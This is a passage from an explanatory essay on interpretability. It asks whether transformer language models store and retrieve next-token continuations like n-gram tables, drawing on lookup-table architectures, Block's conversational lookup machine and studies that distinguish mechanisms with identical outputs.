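Cheng and colleagues also switched Engram off in a trained model. The model kept 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt, but only 29% (on TriviaQA) to 44% on factual knowledge.

The effect also appears in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set its tables to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*, and the model's accuracy on PopQA fell from about 52% to 16%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong.

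These drops show where the models store facts, but they greatly overstate how much a transformer needs a table. Keeping 29% of its TriviaQA score would leave the Engram model with about 15, while the comparison model, which never had a table, scored 48.8. A transformer without a table evidently learns most of the same facts and stores them elsewhere. When a table is available, training puts the facts there instead, and the rest of the network is never trained to work without it. Cheng and colleagues warn that switching the tables off puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training.

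Chen and colleagues also measured when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash relies on its tables. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, the rows for "The" came up about half a million times and those for "Pianoplayers" at most 15 times.

The network seems to use the tables mainly for rare names and to need them less for common phrases. This is almost the opposite of counting, where common contexts have the most reliable rows. The answer to the question about "Pianoplayers", Anthony Burgess, doesn't have to follow the title anywhere in the training text. The rows for the title more likely help to identify the book than list the words that come after it.

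The gate also changes with the wider context, so the lookup's contribution depends on the computation around it. For the row belonging to "a good", the sum of the squared gate values was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

### COUNT: a transformer that receives actual counts

Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) tested continuation tables more directly in *The COUNT*, because their table contained real continuations and stayed fixed during training. They counted runs of up to six tokens in Dolma 3, the training text of the Olmo 3 models. For each context, they stored the most frequent next tokens and those tokens' stupid-backoff scores.

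The network receives this information as a vector. COUNT makes it by adding up the vectors that the model's output layer already has for the likely continuations, weighted by their scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} S(t \mid h)\, v_t$$

The first sum covers the $m$ longest matching contexts $h$, and the second covers the stored continuations $t$ of each one. $S$ is the score, and $v_t$ is the output layer's vector for $t$. After "the tired dog", a table that stores two continuations would give two-thirds of the vector for "slept" plus one-third of the vector for "barked". The model adds $f$ to the vector of the current token before the first layer, then processes the result as usual.

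Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, using tables of up to 797 gigabytes. They estimate that an ordinary transformer would need 46% to 89% more computation to reach the same loss on general text, and 6% to 56% more to reach the same loss on answers to test questions. Mixing the counts with the model's final prediction, as Liu and colleagues did with infini-gram, gave smaller gains, perhaps because the model's later layers then can't determine when the counts are relevant.

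If ordinary transformers of this size already had complete continuation counts and could use them without extra computation, supplying the counts should make little difference. The gains therefore suggest that these models either lack some of the counts or use computation to work out something equivalent. The results don't show which, and a larger transformer might gain less.

The billion-parameter models were trained on at most about 40 billion tokens, but the counts came from the full corpus of roughly 6 trillion, so part of the benefit must come from text outside the models' training data. A table built only from each model's own training tokens would better indicate how much of its training text a transformer fails to retain.

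The table's contents are also easy to change after training. Magnusson and colleagues mixed in counts from mathematical, biomedical or legal text, with a weight of one quarter, without changing the network's parameters. The loss on test questions fell in all three fields, but average accuracy improved only in mathematics and law. Because only the table changed, the new continuations must have caused the improvement, which is direct evidence that a transformer can use stored continuations supplied in this form. An ordinary transformer has no separate table to change, so the same experiment can't show whether it does anything similar.

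## Whether the same outputs imply the same mechanism

COUNT uses stored continuations because its designers gave it a table of them. For an ordinary transformer, researchers would have to show that something similar happens inside the network, and a close match between its predictions and a table's is only part of the case. There are three separate claims here, each stronger than the one before:

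1. Reproduction: the table's next-token distributions are close to the transformer's.
2. Storage: the transformer's parameters contain statistics equivalent to the table's rows.
3. Retrieval: the transformer makes its predictions by finding the right stored row and reading out the continuations.

Storage here means that someone could recover the continuations of a context from the parameters by a simple method, without running the whole network. The storage claim needs this strict meaning because, in a loose sense, any system that gives the right answers contains them. For example, a pocket calculator displays 56 for 7 × 8 even though no part of it holds that product.

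A transformer could also store statistics without relying on them for its predictions. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks still matched the bigram table closely after the full models' predictions had moved away from it.

### A times table and a way of multiplying

Suppose Ada has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, while Ben has memorised no products but can add. To multiply 7 by 8, Ada recalls the answer and Ben adds up eight sevens. Both answer all 144 questions in the table correctly. A printed copy of the table therefore reproduces Ben's answers perfectly, even though he doesn't store or look up any products.

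Asking for 13 × 12 will reveal the difference, though repeating the same questions won't. Ben adds up twelve thirteens and gets 156, while Ada has no entry to recall. She could use the nearest entry, 12 × 12, much as an n-gram table shortens a context it can't match, but she would then wrongly answer 144.

If Ada did answer 156, she might have recalled 144 and added 12. Many people mix recall and calculation. In long multiplication, for example, they follow a procedure but use a memorised product at each step. A correct answer to a question outside the table can therefore show that someone does more than recall entries, but not whether they recall or work out the answers inside it, such as 7 × 8.

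Even for problems inside the table, response times and patterns of errors can reveal the method. Ben, who works out his answers by adding, takes longer over 12 × 12 than over 2 × 2. If Ada, who memorized the table, misremembers 7 × 8 as 54, her answer to 7 × 9 is still correct, whereas a faulty way of adding would make many of Ben's answers wrong.

### A machine that converses by lookup

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds a whole conversation by lookup. His target was a definition of intelligence derived from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The machine works as follows:

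1. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Programmers list every string that reads as a conversation in which one side always replies sensibly.
2. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

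The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, a view he calls psychologism. He accepts that intelligent beings such as Martians might think by very different methods from people. His argument requires only that at least one kind of process doesn't count as thinking.

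He also describes a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block answers the objection that his machine would be impossibly large by saying that it only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, so there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His critics could change the definition to require that the system avoid this explosion in size, but they would then be judging the process as well as the behaviour, which is what he wanted them to concede.

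A table's size matters much more when the question is how an actual transformer works, because no real network could store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. But this limit doesn't rule out continuation tables, which are far smaller because they contain only text that already exists.

### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that their intermediate steps match too. The explanation must specify what each layer computes, and these values must be close to the layer's actual values on a stated range of inputs.

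Infini-gram can't meet the second standard as it stands, because shortening a context, counting and dividing don't correspond to particular layers. Someone would first have to propose which layers find the match and which hold the counts. Svete and Cotterell's construction is specific enough to test this way, because it assigns each step to a part of the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi relate this to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. Ada and Ben solve the same problem with different algorithms. The retrieval claim is about the algorithm, so matching answers can't establish it.

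*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, by Oh and Jin (2026), argues that even perfect agreement wouldn't close this gap. It is about scientists who train a network to predict something in the world, then study the network to learn how that thing works. Three cases build up the argument:

- Several networks detected a lung infection partly from the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. This worked because the images of sick and healthy patients came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance, which exposed the problem.
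- Suppose instead that a network relies on how patients are positioned, and sick patients are positioned differently everywhere researchers can test. Collecting more images wouldn't help. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would settle the matter, but researchers would have to create that case deliberately.
- Finally, suppose two networks both make correct predictions for every possible input, but only one works in the same way as the disease. Their outputs are identical, so a scientist who had only the outputs could identify the right one only by luck.

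For continuation tables, the transformer corresponds to the disease and the table to the network. The argument about outputs applies here too. Oh and Jin say that evidence about structure must come from elsewhere, for example from interventions, and a transformer is much easier to intervene on than a disease because researchers can read and change every parameter.

### Two ways to add on a clock

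Networks sometimes learn different algorithms for the same function. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. There are only 3,481 possible questions, so a test can include all of them.

The networks usually placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, but they used the circle in different ways. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the two main algorithms would work like this:

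- The Clock algorithm adds the angles. One o'clock is at 30° and seven o'clock is at 210°, so their sum is at 240°, which is eight o'clock.
- The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For every pair that adds up to 8, this midpoint is on the line through 4 and 10, so the line identifies the answer.

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so it can't tell which sum is which. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer $c$ show the difference:

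$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, 30° on an ordinary clock. These are the scores for the correct answer to four sums that all equal 8:

| Sum | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
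| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The trained networks reduced this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because a pair of numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. With only one circle left in place, a Pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly. With three, it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network got all of them right.

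The Clock network was a standard one-layer transformer, and the Pizza network was the same except that its attention was constant. Changing the width of the network or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Zhong and colleagues could tell the algorithms apart partly by their scores. When they isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses were almost identical in the Pizza network (similarity of 0.99) but not in the Clock network (0.33).

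The scores contain evidence about the mechanism that the answers alone don't, which is why total variation distance can sometimes distinguish mechanisms that have perfect top-1 agreement. But different mechanisms could also produce identical scores, so a distance of zero wouldn't show that the mechanisms are the same.

### Simplified transformers that diverge on new data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a simplified version of a transformer that matches the original on familiar data also matches it on new data. The main task uses strings of brackets in which every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. After "( [ ]", for example, the only possible closing bracket is ")".

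In one experiment, two-layer transformers learned from 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Their accuracy was perfect on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on deeper nesting. The first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the bracket to close.

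Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. One version kept only the main directions of variation in the vectors that determine where the model attends. Another sorted these vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. Both used vectors from 1,000 training strings. The third, one-hot attention, needed no data and put all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

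| Simplification | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main directions only | Close match | Worse than the original | Worse than the original |
| Clusters | Close match | Worse than the original | Worse than the original |
| One-hot attention | Close match | Close match | Slightly better than the original |

The simplified model with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the transformer on familiar patterns. Someone who studied this version would wrongly conclude that the transformer couldn't handle new patterns, while someone who studied the one-hot version would expect the transformer to handle deep nesting better than it does.

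The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail. At shallow depths, the original and a version with eight directions made similar mistakes, often attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, the simplified version failed in cases where the original succeeded.

They found a similar problem in four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. The original models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gaps were larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the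 other languages.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that these methods drop some features that matter for new data because those features vary too little in familiar data. Building the simplified versions from more varied data might help. They studied only small models and simplified one part at a time, so the results could differ for large language models.

The experiments didn't test continuation tables, but their results are a reason to be cautious about such tables. The simplified models kept most of the original transformer and still diverged from it on new data. A table keeps none of the transformer, so a match on familiar text is even weaker evidence of a match elsewhere. Nguyen's held-out stories come from the same collection as his training stories, so they are more like the familiar bracket patterns than the new patterns.

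### What agreement can rule out

Agreement is still useful evidence, because it rules out any mechanism that would have made different predictions. Suppose a transformer trained on the toy corpus gives "slept" a probability of 2/3 after "the tired dog" and zero after "the brown dog". It can't be using only the last word, because both phrases end in "dog". The predictions of Nguyen's fully trained transformers were far from those of even the best one-token rule, so they can't be using only the last token either.

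A match is evidence for retrieval over another mechanism only if it is more likely under retrieval than under the other mechanism. Ada and Ben were both certain to answer 56 to 7 × 8, so getting 56 doesn't help us tell which method was used.

This is also why a table with few free choices provides better evidence. Suppose a single rule, chosen beforehand, has a 90% chance of matching the transformer's top token if the transformer uses that rule and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A match then multiplies the odds of the retrieval hypothesis by 4.5. If the researcher adds seven more rules, each with an independent 20% chance of matching, and picks a winner afterwards, at least one rule will match 98% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 83% if it is false. A match then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Nguyen's 78% is weaker evidence for the same reason, because its rules were selected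 in hindsight.

A prediction made in advance also risks being wrong. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about what a science of AI would require, give an example from Charles Darwin. In 1862 he saw an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar was nearly 30 centimetres down, and predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar must pollinate it. Biologists found the moth more than four decades later. The same idea would have been much less impressive if Darwin had proposed it after seeing the moth.

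Rival explanations are best tested on inputs for which they predict different outputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A model could classify the training data correctly either by checking that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group classified these strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on the training data.

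The prompt "the sleepy dog" is a useful test for continuation tables because infini-gram predicts "barked", while a transformer that had learned the meaning of "sleepy" elsewhere would give "slept" a higher probability. Odd table entries, such as those caused by misprints in the training text, would also be informative. No general rule of English would produce a misprint, so a transformer that repeated one in the same context would probably have stored something specific about that passage.

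### Prediction as an aim in itself

We might not need to know a transformer's mechanism if we could predict what it will do. Li and colleagues defend prediction as a separate aim for research on neural networks. They predicted which rule their models would follow on strings such as "))((" from where the models attended on ordinary strings. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule.

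Yet some of these heads worked against that rule. When the researchers replaced the models' attention with uniform attention, models with one type of nesting head got worse at applying the nesting rule to the new strings, while models with the other type got better. Both types predicted the nesting rule equally well, so a good predictor of behaviour doesn't have to be its cause. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average, so testing only on familiar data would have hidden most of its effect.

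By this standard, a continuation table could succeed completely even if transformers never retrieve continuations. But the table would have to predict the transformer's behaviour on text that nobody has yet given the transformer, so choosing a rule after seeing the transformer's output doesn't count. Tables with fixed rules fail on many of the most important prompts, such as those with invented names.

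Biderman and colleagues consider prediction necessary but not sufficient for understanding. For example, researchers could forecast a property of a new model by fitting a curve to earlier models without knowing what produces that property.

Predicting a model's behaviour could be enough to warn users about prompts on which it is likely to fail, which is one of the uses Li and colleagues have in mind, but it isn't enough to correct a false fact inside the model without damaging anything else. It is also hard to know when a prediction method will stop working. Li and colleagues could check theirs because they had hundreds of similar models whose behaviour on the new strings they could measure, but nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a large chatbot.

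### Are language models "just" lookup tables?

People who call a language model "just" a lookup table usually mean that it does nothing important besides retrieve stored text.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue against the deflationary view that language models learn to predict text from surface statistics alone, and so are still essentially n-gram models on a far larger scale. They acknowledge that this is the simplest explanation of what the models do. Studies of continuation tables also give the view some support, since simple counts account for much of a model's behaviour, especially early in training.

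A training task doesn't determine how a system performs it. A teacher could train both Ada and Ben by marking their answers to the same 144 questions, and the two could still arrive at their answers differently. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model only predicts tokens, and so can't reason, because it learned by predicting them. They add that chatbots also receive further training with other goals.

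Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not literally like Block's machine. Models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that doesn't occur in their training data.

A defender of tables could answer that generating new text rules out only a table of complete passages. A table of word pairs from the toy corpus can generate "a tired dog ate", which isn't in the corpus, by joining pairs from different sentences. New text is therefore evidence against continuation tables only if they couldn't have produced it by shortening and combining contexts.

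Millière and Buckner take seriously a more careful version of scepticism, which holds that models can handle cases that resemble their training examples but fail on cases that don't. Sceptics point out that small changes to the wording of a problem can sharply reduce a model's performance. Millière and Buckner agree that a correct answer doesn't prove competence, since the model may have seen the problem before or used a shortcut. They add that a wrong answer doesn't prove incompetence, because something unrelated to the ability may have caused the error.

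They recommend controlled tests and experiments on the network itself. In one study they describe, models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs are adjacent could still make a verb agree with a subject many words away. Like asking for 13 × 12, this tests a pattern that has no examples in the training text. In another study, erasing information about singular and plural from inside a model made it worse at verb agreement, so the model must have been using that information.

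Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models develop some forms of understanding. One piece of evidence is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly becomes good at new ones. Its internal complexity often falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a list of answers with a rule. A network that only collected counts shouldn't do this. However, the best-understood examples of grokking are in small networks trained on tasks such as clock arithmetic, where a short rule gives every answer. Most English text has no such rule, so a language model may have to keep many of its memorised examples.

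Their other main evidence comes from features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to particular things. Researchers found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge, whatever the topic. An exact-match table stores each wording in a separate row, and nothing links the rows that are about the same thing.

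A defender of tables could accept this and treat the feature as a search key. Nearest-neighbour tables already use a transformer's vectors to match different wordings, so the model might first recognise the bridge and then look up what usually follows. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the last step, but calling the whole system "just" a lookup table omits the earlier step of recognising the same bridge in an English sentence and in a photograph, which is most of the task.

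The mechanism could also differ from one prediction to the next. A transformer might retrieve "a" after "Once upon" but work out a translation into an invented language, just as Ada might recall 7 × 8 but calculate 13 × 12. Evidence of retrieval in one case would then not be evidence of retrieval in the other.

### Which tests bear on which claims

| Test | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
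|---|---|---|
| Compare the transformer with a table fixed in advance, on ordinary held-out text | Reproduction on similar text | Storage and retrieval, because a different procedure could give the same predictions |
| Compare them where the table and a rival explanation disagree | Reproduction on unfamiliar text; a mismatch counts against retrieval from that table | How the transformer handles familiar text |
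| Recover continuations from the parameters | Storage | Whether the transformer uses them |
| Remove or edit training text and train again | Storage, if only predictions after that exact wording change | Whether the transformer looks the continuations up |
| Change the stored continuations of one context inside the network | Retrieval, if predictions for that context change to match and others don't | Whether the transformer treats other contexts in the same way |

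For the toy corpus, a convincing test of retrieval would swap the stored probabilities of "slept" and "barked" after "the tired dog". The transformer should then favour "barked" there, and its predictions after "the brown dog" and "the tired cat" should stay the same. Chang and Bergen's experiment wasn't this specific, because switching off the bigram subnetwork made the model's text incoherent everywhere.
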